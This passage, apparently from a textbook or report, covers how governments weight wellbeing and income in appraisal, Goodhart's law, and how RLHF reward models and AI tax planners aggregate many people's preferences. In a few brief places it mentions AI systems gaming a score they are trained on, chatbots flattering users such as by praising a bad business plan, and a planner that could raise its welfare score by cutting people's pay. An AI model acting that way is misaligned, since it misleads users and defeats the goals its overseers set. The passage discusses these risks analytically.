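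The price of a point is the same for everyone, so the method gives no priority to people with worse lives.

The half-point is probably a bigger worry for the council than the price. If similar people outside the programme improved by 0.2 points over the same year, the programme caused only 0.3. It would then have produced 120 WELLBYs at about £8,300 each, before allowing for uneven steps on the satisfaction scale. The gain also depends on who signs up. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) cites evidence that people with lower wellbeing gain more from cultural activities and green space, so a result from one group may not apply to another.

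That guidance is still current. Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury would update the guidance. The Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, offered a meeting with a minister but did not offer a revision.

### Counting a pound by who receives it

Most appraisals use money rather than satisfaction. Cost-benefit analysis adds up what a policy is worth to everyone who gains and subtracts what it costs everyone who loses. In its basic form, a pound counts the same for A as for E, which amounts to setting ε to 0.

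*The Green Book* (UK government, 2026), the Treasury's rulebook for judging spending proposals, allows analysts to weight the pounds instead:

weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3

The exponent, which serves as ε, is 1.3, an estimate from international evidence of how fast the value of extra money falls as people get richer. A pound to someone on half the median income therefore counts about 2.5 times (2^1.3) as much as a pound to someone on the median, and a pound to someone on twice the median counts about 0.4 times as much.

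In the five-person society the median income is C's 30 thousand. The table applies the formula to the changes from Today, in thousands.

| Person | Weight | Growth | Growth, weighted | Transfer | Transfer, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 0 | 0 | +8 | +33 |
| B | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | +4 | +7 |
| C | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| D | 0.7 | +10 | +7 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.2 | +40 | +8 | −24 | −5 |
| Total | | +50 | +15 | −10 | +37 |

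The weights reverse the ranking. They also exaggerate Transfer's lead, because A's weight should fall as A's income rises from 10 to 18 thousand. Adjusting every weight as incomes change gives about 24 for Transfer and 13 for Growth.

The UK government's rules require analysts to print weighted results beside unweighted ones, so a minister would see both sets of totals. The rules also forbid rejecting a proposal merely because its ratio of benefits to costs falls below some threshold, since important benefits may have no money value. According to Dunton (2026), in *Treasury unveils streamlined Green Book guidance*, the Treasury says that investment decisions no longer rest solely on such ratios. Critics had complained that the old guidance favoured London and the South East. The rules define social value as value to UK residents, so if F lives abroad, the pollution damage to F's farm does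 not count.

### The American reversal

The United States tried something similar and gave it up within fifteen months. In November 2023 the White House budget office replaced Circular A-4, its 2003 guidance on how agencies should analyse regulations, with a version that let them weight costs and benefits by income, using an ε of 1.4. Agencies still had to publish conventional estimates (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024. In January 2025 the incoming administration ordered its withdrawal (White House, 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*), and the 2003 version returned the next month.

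The draft also drew technical objections. The budget office had asked nine experts to review it. One of them, Blomquist (2025), compared their comments in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* and concluded that all but one wanted unweighted net benefits as the main estimate. Several thought weights could be a useful supplement. But it is often hard to tell who ends up paying for a regulation, since a firm may pass the cost to its customers or its workers. Economists also disagree about ε, and a single weighted total hides that disagreement from the officials who should settle it. Christina Romer, another reviewer, suggested that agencies report costs and benefits for each income group before applying any weights. That seems the best of the proposals, because readers could then apply their own ε.

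A more technical objection is that weights can count poverty twice. Suppose people on the median income would pay $100 for a small reduction in their risk of dying, and people on half that income would pay $50. American agencies usually value the reduction at the average for everyone, here $100, which already doubles the poorer group's figure. An ε of 1.4 justifies multiplying their $50 by about 2.6, to $132. Applying that weight to the $100 instead gives $264, twice the justified amount.

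### Leaving redistribution to taxes

Many economists would keep weights out of such decisions even if everyone agreed on ε. Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Should Legal Rules Favor the Poor?*, imagine rich people's yachts colliding with poor fishermen's boats. A court could redistribute money to the fishermen by making the yacht owners pay more than the damage they cause. But if the rich expect to lose an extra 1 per cent of their income, they have the same reason to work less whether a court or a tax collector takes it. The inflated damages also make yacht owners too cautious at sea. A tax achieves the same redistribution without this effect, and it reaches all poor people, not just those in collisions.

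Kaplow and Shavell allow exceptions. If yachting takes up time that owners would otherwise spend working, discouraging it could partly offset the way taxes discourage work. But the same reasoning could favour the rich, for example by encouraging private jets that save them time, so it doesn't support favouring the poor in general.

Their argument is strong where a government actually adjusts its taxes. But if a new road costs A 2 thousand and the legislature never compensates A, the possibility of compensation does not help A. An analyst in a transport ministry cannot change the tax code, and may reasonably want the minister to know that the losers are poor.

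Hendren (2019), in *Efficient Welfare Weights*, shows that even someone who cares only about efficiency should give more weight to gains for the poor than to gains for the rich. Taxes discourage work, so moving money to the poor through the tax system is costly, and moving it back to the rich by cutting taxes saves some of that cost. Hendren estimates from American tax records that giving up $1 of benefit to the poor could provide $1.50 to $2 for the rich. A project that gives the rich $1.25 and costs the poor $1 is therefore wasteful, because a tax cut could give the rich more at the same cost to the poor.

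These weights are far smaller than the British ones, under which a pound to A counts 20 times as much as a pound to E. Hendren's weights also have a different purpose, which is to help a government find the cheapest way to redistribute. He says they cannot show how much redistribution is desirable. A spending programme with the same gains and losses as Transfer would deliver one pound for every £1.71 it took. On Hendren's figures that is about as good as using taxes, but whether to do it at all still depends on ε.

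### Governments that adopted wellbeing goals

The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP wants governments to build its indicators into planning, budgets and accountability. A few governments had already tried this with their own measures.

New Zealand's 2019 Wellbeing Budget set five priorities, including mental health and child wellbeing, and ministers had to show how their spending bids would serve them. The best-known result was a NZ$1.9 billion package for mental health, with a new service based in general practices. The wellbeing framework may not be the only reason for the package, because a government inquiry had called for wider access to mental health care the year before. The Mental Health and Wellbeing Commission later found that the general-practice service was expanding on schedule, while services designed for Māori, Pacific and young people lagged behind. After the 2023 election,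 a new government dropped the wellbeing label from its budgets.

An Act of 2015 requires public bodies in Wales to work towards seven wellbeing goals, and created a commissioner to speak for future generations. In 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled a motorway around Newport that the commissioner had opposed but a planning inspector had recommended after a long inquiry. Drakeford cited its cost, but said he would have refused it for its environmental damage even if the money had been available, and that he gave this damage more weight than the inspector had. This is a clear case of different weights producing a different decision. The Act has had less effect on routine work. In 2020 the Auditor General for Wales found good examples of public bodies applying it, but wanted them to do so much more consistently.

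Officials in Bhutan score draft policies against the domains of Gross National Happiness. According to a widely repeated account, 19 of 24 officials favoured joining the World Trade Organization before they scored the proposal, and 19 opposed it afterwards. Scoring the proposal made them consider effects on culture and stress that they had presumably overlooked, although the scores were their own guesses, not measured outcomes. In 2022, Bhutan dissolved the commission that ran the screening and moved its work elsewhere in government.

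All three cases show that a framework can change what officials discuss, and sometimes what they decide. It is much harder to tell whether anyone's life improved as a result, because no one can observe how the same country would have fared without the framework.

### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. The usual version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. People who gain from a higher score look for the cheapest way to raise it, which may not be the way the target's designers had in mind. (AI systems trained to raise a score can do the same.)

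English ambulance services had a target of reaching most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, who studied the health service's targets in the early 2000s, reported that about a third of the services had "corrected" slower times to under eight minutes. When family doctors had to see patients within 48 hours, some practices stopped taking bookings more than 48 hours ahead. The targets also did some good. Carol Propper and colleagues found that long waits for hospital treatment fell in England compared with Scotland, which did not put its hospitals under the same pressure.

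Rankings can go wrong in the same way. The World Bank's *Doing Business* ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. For India it looked only at Delhi and Mumbai, so reforms elsewhere could not improve the country's rank. The Bank ended the ranking in 2021, after outside investigators concluded that pressure from its leadership had led staff to alter China's data, which moved China from 85th to 78th.

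The council's programme could also easily look more effective than it is. If its managers recruit people at a particularly bad moment in their lives, most will feel somewhat better a year later whatever the programme does. If staff collect the scores in person, people may give more favourable answers than they would to a stranger.

### Warning signs and safeguards

Some of these problems show up in the data. If many ambulance response times fall just below an eight-minute target, that is suspicious, because the emergencies themselves would not produce that pattern. A score is also suspicious if it climbs while closely related measures stay flat, or jumps when its definition changes. If life satisfaction rises in the council's own survey but not in a national survey of the same area, the council should find out why before it expands the programme.

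Independent checks can confirm such suspicions. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated on tests in at least 4 to 5 per cent of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. They looked for classes with unusual runs of identical answers and large gains that vanished the following year. When the city retested some classes under supervision, scores fell sharply in the suspect classes but held up in those with honest gains, so the audit also protected good teachers.

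Using several measures makes it harder for a government to improve the figures by neglecting whatever they leave out. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, now publishes seven headline measures side by side, including life satisfaction, trust in other people, GDP per head and greenhouse gas emissions per head. If a government raised satisfaction at the expense of future generations, the emissions figure might reveal it. This protection is weaker if ministers can choose which of the seven to talk about, so it helps to agree in advance which ones will be used to decide whether a policy continues.

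Fixed limits protect things that a government does not want to trade for other benefits. Under the American Clean Air Act, regulators must set air-quality standards to protect health without considering the cost, so even a large economic benefit cannot justify a looser standard. Emissions of the main pollutants have fallen by more than three quarters since 1970, while the economy has grown several times over, though cleaner technology and the decline of heavy industry also helped. Limits still depend on honest measurement, because a city could meet a pollution limit by moving its monitor to a park instead of cleaning the air.

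## Turning many people's feedback into an AI system's objective

A chatbot's developers face a problem much like the government's choice between Growth and Transfer, because one system serves many people who want different things from it. Developers ask people to judge the system's answers and train it to give answers that would be judged well. They seldom write down a social welfare function, but this training already contains a rule for combining people's judgements. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey what is known about that rule in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

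### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same question, and a person (an annotator) picks the better one. Developers repeat this with many questions and many annotators.
2. The developers fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score, so that the scores predict the annotators' choices as well as possible.
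3. They train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the way it wrote before.

The standard formula for the second step is the Bradley–Terry model:

chance of picking A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(A's score − B's score)))

An annotator has a 50 per cent chance of picking A over an option with the same score, and a 73 per cent chance if A's score is 1 higher. If 60 per cent of annotators pick A, the best fit puts A's score about 0.4 ahead.

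Training can then make the model give a slightly more popular answer almost every time. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each answer with probability proportional to its old probability times e^(s × score), where s is the strength of the training. If the model used to give A and B equally often and s is 10, it now gives A 98 per cent of the time, although four people in ten prefer B.

The formula treats disagreement as random error around one true score, which is reasonable when annotators check arithmetic. But when two people disagree about how blunt a doctor should be, they differ in preference rather than by error, and any single score must favour one preference or compromise between them.

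### The Borda count inside the score

Suppose there are unlimited comparisons and the reward model can give each answer any score. The scores predict the share of comparisons each answer wins against randomly drawn rivals. If an answer's predicted share is too low, raising its score improves the fit, and if it is too high, lowering its score does. At the best fit, the predicted share therefore equals the actual share for every answer. Since answers with higher scores have higher predicted shares, the answers that win more often have the higher scores.

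Borda's method ranks options by how often they beat the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, pointed out that standard reward fitting ranks options this way when annotators differ in ways the developers cannot see. The underlying mathematics goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1920s work on scoring tournaments.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. If we count each person's choice between every pair of colours, red wins 7 times, blue 6 and green 2. A reward model trained on these choices would put red first, although three of the five people prefer blue to red. A defender of this method, known as the Borda count, can reply that two people rank blue last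 and nobody ranks red last. The method favours answers that most people find acceptable. This can protect a minority from something it hates, but it can also put bland answers ahead of ones that some people love.

Borda's breach of Arrow's independence condition is harder to defend. Here it means that the result depends on green, since without green, blue beats red by three votes to two. A chatbot's candidates are whatever answers the model happened to write. If it wrote three versions of red, three of blue and one of green, blue would come first. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues have a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but someone still has to decide what counts as a near-copy.

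Even cleaning the data can change which answer ranks first. Many developers replace conflicting judgements of a pair with the majority's choice before they fit the scores. Answers then rank by how many pairs they win, and blue wins both of its pairs, so it ranks first.

Real reward models also cannot score each answer independently, because they calculate scores from features that answers share. Luise Ge and colleagues proved that a simple model of this kind can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. This can happen because getting that pair wrong lets the model fit the other comparisons better.

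### When some people care much more

Suppose 60 people out of 100 prefer answer A by 1 unit of wellbeing, and the other 40 prefer answer B by 10 units. A wins a vote 60 to 40. But choosing A gains its supporters 60 units in total, and choosing B gains its supporters 400, so a utilitarian picks B. With only two answers, the Borda count gives the same result as the vote, so the reward model scores A higher.

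The result improves when people choose inconsistently. Suppose each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own wellbeing in place of the scores. People who prefer A by 1 unit then pick it only 73 per cent of the time, while those who prefer B by 10 almost always pick B. A wins 44 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model scores B higher.

This correction is limited because nobody can pick B more than 100 per cent of the time. If only 25 people prefer B by 10 and 75 prefer A by 1, A wins 55 per cent of comparisons, although B produces 175 more units in total. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) derives a similar bias for reward models that add up weighted features, where standard fitting discounts the preferences of people who feel strongly.

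A different problem arises when one answer gives everyone 2 units, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal, but maximin and the Nash product rule both rank the first answer higher, the latter because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Half the annotators pick each answer, whichever one is more equal, so developers who want the more equal answer cannot identify it from one comparison per person.

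### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the cost of seeing only comparisons. They define a method's distortion as the best average wellbeing that was possible divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case. Wellbeing from an answer runs from 0 to 1, and a number β sets how reliably people pick the answer that is better for them. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

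(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β))

Without the penalty for drifting, the distortion of standard reward fitting is at most the square of that figure.

| β | Chance of picking an answer that is better by 0.2 | Best guarantee any method can give | Upper limit for standard fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 73% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 88% | 5.0 | 25 |

The possible loss grows as people choose more reliably, because reliable choices reveal less about how much people care. Suppose a special answer gives a fifth of people 1 and everyone else nothing, for an average of 0.2. Each of many other answers gives that fifth nothing and everyone else 0.1, for an average of 0.08. When β is 5, every answer wins about half its comparisons, so no method can identify the special answer from the data.

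A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average, without using scores. For the three ways of dividing 30 thousand that made majority voting cycle, it would pick each a third of the time. But if one answer beats every other, Nash learning always gives that answer. When 60 people consistently pick A and 40 consistently pick B, it chooses A, as a majority vote would.

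Gölz and colleagues also found cases in which the distortion of standard training grows exponentially with β. In their example, most comparisons involve a popular answer that the original model almost never writes. The penalty for drifting from the original model keeps the trained model from writing it either. That leaves two other answers, whose scores mostly reflect how they fared in comparisons with the popular one.

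*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to this mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the original model gives. If the two match and developers cap the scores, the distortion grows only in proportion to β, the best possible rate. So disagreement among users does not by itself make standard training fail badly, but reusing old comparisons to train a new model is riskier.

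### Asking better questions

Asking each person for a second comparison can reveal much more about how strong people's preferences are. If annotators judge the same pair twice, those with strong preferences will usually repeat their answer, while those who barely care will often switch. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences are distributed. Developers could then maximise the sum, the product or any other social welfare function. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can achieve much the same, and the time someone takes to choose may also indicate how close the choice was.

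Choosing between AI models sometimes requires people to say how much better an answer is, not just which answer is better. Suppose one version of a chatbot gives better recipes and another gives better advice about medicines. Two users might agree on which version wins each comparison but need different versions, because one cares mostly about cooking. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no method limited to comparisons can always find the best model. Asking how strongly someone prefers an answer solves this problem for one user. To add up several users' answers, developers must also assume that all the users use the scale in the same way. Governments make the same assumption when they average life satisfaction.

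### Serving the groups that do worst

MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, fits a separate reward model for each group and trains the language model to raise the lowest group's score. It applies maximin to groups instead of individuals, so it can still neglect someone whose tastes differ from the rest of their group. It also needs enough data about each group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) tests it on film reviews, where the majority wants positive reviews and the minority wants short ones. As the minority's share of the data shrinks, the results get worse for the minority, which the method is supposed to protect. The paper's proposed fix is to use everyone's data to learn what the groups' preferences have in common.

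If developers know which groups a user belongs to, they can give different users different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, built a method that does this even when groups overlap, and tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They turned each person's ratings into a single comparison for training and held back some people's ratings to measure the results. The six groups were everyone, plus five defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home.

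| Method | Worst group's distortion, coffee | Worst group's distortion, chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers depend on group | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, same mix for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Here a distortion of 1.28 means the best fixed mix for that group would have given it 28 per cent more. Nash learning did worse than serving coffees at random because it raised the average for the whole population while lowering it for several groups. Random choice did badly in the other test partly because two of the six chatbot answers were factually wrong. That test is weaker evidence about people because the ratings came from a language model playing sixteen characters. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups after looking at part of the data, so the gain might be smaller for other groups.

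Developers can also keep several reward models. One approach fits a small set whose scores reflect how opinion is divided in the population, so that if 60 per cent of people prefer answer A, about 60 per cent of the models score it higher. The chatbot can then show several answers, or use the model that best fits the user. Personalising answers may reinforce what the user already believes.

Sometimes the chatbot can ask users what they want. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model a system that has to guess details a user left out. Suppose a holiday plan has ten yes-or-no details. Four fifths of users usually want one set of choices, the rest usually want the opposite, and each user differs from their group's usual choices on one detail in ten. A user's score is the number of details the plan gets right, including any the system asks about, minus one for each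 detail it asks about.

| | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 9 | 1 | 7.4 |
| One question | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

One question hardly changes the average but makes the two groups equally well off. A utilitarian would be nearly indifferent to asking it, while a prioritarian would clearly want to.

### Choosing each person's welfare directly

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, recast the problem as a choice between sets of consequences for people. If a system decides which of two patients gets a kidney, its impact is a list of how far its decisions favour each feature, such as youth or years spent waiting. A person's welfare is the sum of the entries in this list, each multiplied by how much that person cares about the feature.

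Because welfare is then a simple sum, a designer can maximise the total while setting a floor for each person or group. A floor of zero means nobody does worse than if the system chose at random, and setting the highest floor that everyone can reach gives the maximin solution. Meeting a floor amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. These weights follow from the floor, whereas with ε the designer chooses them in advance.

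Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on people's choices about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, whom a vehicle should spare in trolley problems, and chatbot answers. In the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 annotators, both the utilitarian optimum and standard fitting left some people worse off than random choice would. Floors prevented this, but higher floors lowered the average, and most of that drop came from protecting a few people. The conflict was milder for kidneys and food, where people mostly agreed on which features should count but disagreed about how much. All these results assume that the chosen features capture what people care about.

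The framework also shows that a model fitted in the standard way has, on average, the same effect as picking an annotator at random for each question and following that person's choice. This holds if the questions are like those in the training data and further training does not exaggerate the majority's lead. A group's weight is then its share of the judgements, so F has zero weight if F's country supplies no annotators.

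### Who gives the feedback

Annotators are often contractors, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a model trained on the pooled judgements of an unrepresentative group does not optimise society's preferences. If the 40 people in 100 who prefer B by 10 units make up only a tenth of the annotators, A wins 66 per cent of comparisons, even with the inconsistent choices that previously favoured B.

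Recruiting a representative panel would correct that error, but a minority can still lose out when a single score averages its preferences with everyone else's. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues for preserving disagreements while fitting the scores, because corrections after release address only the effects of the problem and not its cause.

### Preferences over answers and wellbeing

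The kidney example raises a more basic problem, because the floors protect the people who gave their views on who should get a kidney, not the patients who need one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this kind of gap is common. Annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether it makes their own lives go better. If B and D compare two replies to a grieving stranger, neither has anything to gain, so adding up their choices does not measure total wellbeing.

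People's judgements of what they would enjoy can also differ from their judgements of what is best overall. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the writers would have good reason to object. If most annotators miss an antisemitic allusion, a majority will call it harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more say to the people most affected or, in the copyright case, giving the writers a veto.

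*Positive Alignment* (2026) points out that even when users judge answers for themselves, they may prefer flattery to the truth or a quick answer to real understanding. If a chatbot praises E's bad business plan, E may rate the answer highly until the business fails. *Position* (2026) rejects aggregated preferences as a target altogether, arguing that even coherent preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. Somebody would then have to decide which of other people's preferences to overrule.

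One reply is to collect better-informed preferences. *RLHS* (2025) describes a method in which people rate a model's advice only after seeing a simulation of what would happen if they followed it. Models trained this way served users' underlying interests better than models trained on immediate reactions. But the method depends on an accurate simulation, and it does not help people who have learned to expect too little.

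A desire theorist can also deny that preferences and wellbeing differ so much. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls desire theory perhaps the most popular theory of wellbeing. But someone's choice between two paragraphs is weak evidence of their global desires, which are desires about their life as a whole. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preferences as a guide in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can readily weigh cost against quality.

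For general assistants, they would replace preferences with standards that suit the role and that the people affected agree on. A good assistant admits when it is unsure what someone wants, leaves hard choices to the user and refuses to help harm others. People disagree about such standards too, and Halpern and colleagues note that even a written set of principles for a model comes from combining many people's views. People may still agree more easily on standards than on answers. The 60 people who prefer A and the 40 who prefer B could all accept a rule that the chatbot ask which one the user wants.

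## Giving an AI system a welfare measure to maximise

Some researchers have trained an AI system to maximise an explicit welfare measure, instead of leaving the measure implicit in people's feedback. The best-known example is the AI Economist, which researchers at the software company Salesforce developed between 2020 and 2022 to design taxes.

### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated economy in which four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Each worker is a program that learns to earn more with less effort. Another program, the planner, sets tax rates for seven income bands at the start of each of ten tax years, and the workers get the revenue back in equal shares. The workers and the planner learn at the same time, so the workers adapt when the rates change.

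One of the planner's targets was

score = total income × (1 − Gini × n ÷ (n − 1))

where n is the number of workers. The fraction corrects for small groups. With five people it is 5 ÷ 4, which raises the Gini's maximum from 0.8 to 1. The table applies the formula to the five-person society, with incomes in thousands.

| | Total income | Equality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 200 | 0.50 | 100 |
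| Growth | 250 | 0.42 | 105 |
| Transfer | 190 | 0.65 | 124 |

Transfer wins easily because the score gives more weight to poorer people's incomes. For five people, the score is equivalent to multiplying the incomes, from poorest to richest, by 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, and adding the results. The richest person's income has no weight, however many people there are. E's extra 40 thousand under Growth therefore adds nothing to the score, and a planner could destroy 60 thousand of E's income today without lowering it. Sen's index, which lacks the correction, gives E's income a small positive weight.

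In the four-worker economy, the learned taxes raised the score by over 12 per cent compared with a standard tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. With ten workers, the gain was 8.6 per cent. An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), also reports that the learned taxes raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered production by 11 per cent compared with no taxes.

The learned tax schedule had its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest in the bands on either side. Zheng and colleagues could give no intuitive explanation for the planner's schedules. High earners learned to cut their tax bills by shifting income between years, so that more of it fell into low-tax bands. The simulation also showed a side effect that the Saez formula ignores. When the rate rose in a band that only the most skilled builder reached, that builder bought less wood and stone, and the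 poorest workers earned less.

The planner could instead maximise what Zheng and colleagues call a utilitarian target, although it weights each worker's utility by the inverse of their income and so gives priority to the poor. The Saez formula always beat a version of the US federal tax schedule on this target, but often did worse than the schedule on equality times income, especially with ten workers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* likewise notes that the ranking of tax policies depends on the welfare function, and on workers responding only in ways the simulation includes. Real taxpayers have other options, such as emigrating. Zheng and colleagues said their results were not ready for use as real policy.

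Later projects have mostly changed the simulated people and kept similar targets. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) still defines overall social welfare as equality times production. *TaxAgent* (2025) uses a language model as the planner and reports more equality than under the Saez formula, with little loss of production. *ADAGE* (2025) targets households' own utility, and its planner raised welfare by getting people to work less, which would have counted as a failure under a GDP target.

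In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the workers with up to 100 characters played by a language model, with skills and backgrounds based on American census data. Their score divides each worker's utility by the worker's pre-tax income and adds up the results. If a worker with positive utility has their pay halved but a rebate leaves them just as well off, their contribution to the score doubles. A capable enough planner could therefore raise "social welfare" by reducing people's pay.

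### Letting people vote on the target

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, avoided choosing a welfare function by training an AI system to win votes. Groups of four people played an investment game for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received the same or less. Whatever they paid into a common fund grew by 60 per cent and was then shared out according to a rule. The researchers trained programs to imitate human players, and trained the AI system to find the rule that most of these programs would vote for.

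New groups of people then played under the AI system's rule and a rival rule, and voted on which to use again.

| Rival rule | Votes for the AI system's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Shares in proportion to coins paid in | 60.8% |
| Shares in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins paid in | 54.5% |

The winning rule resembled the last of these rivals, but returned almost nothing to players who paid in less than about half their coins. When starting incomes were most unequal, it did not reliably beat that rival.

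A majority vote could let three poorer players exploit a rich one, and roughly this happened when the researchers replaced the imitations of people with programs that sought only their own gain. The resulting rule paid mostly the three poorer players, the rich one soon stopped contributing, and everyone lost out. Human players preferred the original rule by 57.2 per cent to 42.8. The ability to withhold money protected the rich player. Someone with nothing to withhold, such as a person too ill to work, would not have that protection against a system that needs only majority support.

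*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) describes a later game in which the target was total earnings rather than votes. A planner lent players money from a shared pool, which ran out if they kept too much. Players earned about 150 per cent more under the AI planner than under the best of three simple rules, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 instead of nearly 0.4. The AI planner briefly stopped lending to players who gave nothing back, whereas the best simple rule tended to exclude them permanently. Equality was a by-product, because each player who stayed in the game helped to refill the pool. A planner that maximised the total would have no such reason to support people who could never contribute.

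### Choosing a principle behind the veil

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested Rawls's method of choosing principles on 2,508 people in five studies. Participants harvested trees in groups of four, where some positions had far more trees than others. They chose between two principles for an AI assistant: helping the most disadvantaged players, or collecting as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who already had plenty. Some chose before they knew their own position, and others chose afterwards.

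In the largest study without a live game, the odds of choosing to help the worst off were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. Three other studies also found an effect. Participants then moved to a new position and chose again. Of those who had chosen the priority principle behind the veil and now stood to lose from it, 66 per cent kept it, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position from the start.

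In the first study, mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk for 6.5 per cent. This counts against the idea that people behind the veil are just being cautious, though some may have thought of fairness only when asked to justify their choice. The veil's effect on choices was no longer significant when the researchers labelled the options "Principle A" and "Principle B", so the word "disadvantaged" may partly explain it. Participants also had only two options, and neither combined a high average with a guaranteed minimum.

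That option won most often in the older laboratory experiments. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated one of these experiments with groups of AI agents, and the option won in 29 of 33 AI groups, compared with 23 of 34 human groups. The AI agents converged more strongly than people had, and their choices varied with the underlying model and the language of their instructions. Consulting simulated citizens costs little, but this evidence suggests it would overstate how much the public agrees.

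### Wellbeing in products

Companies have already tried to build wellbeing into recommender systems. In 2018 Facebook redesigned its feed to favour "meaningful social interactions", citing research on wellbeing. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the new score gave a like 1 point and a substantial comment 30. Quarrels produce many comments, and Facebook's own researchers warned that the change rewarded outrage. Facebook had assumed, as an objective list theorist might, that relationships are good for people, but it measured relationships by counting comments. YouTube instead surveys viewers and tries to predict which videos they would rate at four or five stars. This is closer to a desire theory, although a viewer's opinion of a video is weak evidence of how well their life is going.

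Time spent with AI companions is also a poor guide to users' wellbeing. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) finds that people who kept up heavier use, more companionship or more self-disclosure had lower wellbeing later, after allowing for their wellbeing at the start. The effects were small and only just statistically significant, and unhappiness may also lead people to keep using companions. Still, the results give companies a reason not to treat long conversations as proof of benefit.

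In 2020 the engineering body IEEE published standard 7010, for assessing AI systems' effects on wellbeing. *IEEE 7010* (Schiff and Ayesh, 2020) presents it as guidance for those who design, buy or use such systems. According to *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020), an organisation identifies which of twelve domains its system could affect, consults users and other stakeholders, collects data and repeats the process. The domains include people's feelings, health, work and government. The standard is in effect an objective list, with happiness as one item, laid out as a dashboard. A system cannot maximise the dashboard because it has no total, but a company can satisfy the standard on paper without changing anything.

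Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) do calculate a total score in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*. They put 1,229 questions to 28 language models and scored the answers in seven areas, using other language models to grade the written answers. Six areas come from the index in the Global Flourishing Study, and the seventh is faith. The total is a geometric mean, and the best model scored 72 out of 100. With this formula, a model with 80 in six areas and 20 in faith would score 66, but it would score 80 if faith were left out. Tyler VanderWeele, whose work the benchmark extends, regards religious community as a path to flourishing rather than a component of it.

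Changing the theory changes the results even more. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) graded 20 models on both general and Christian criteria, using the same questions and scoring structure. Scores were about 17 points lower on the Christian criteria, and 31 points lower for faith. Skytland and colleagues attribute this to a secular outlook in the models, but a Buddhist or a strict hedonist would probably also mark down answers written for a general audience. Neither benchmark measures whether anyone who used the models flourished.

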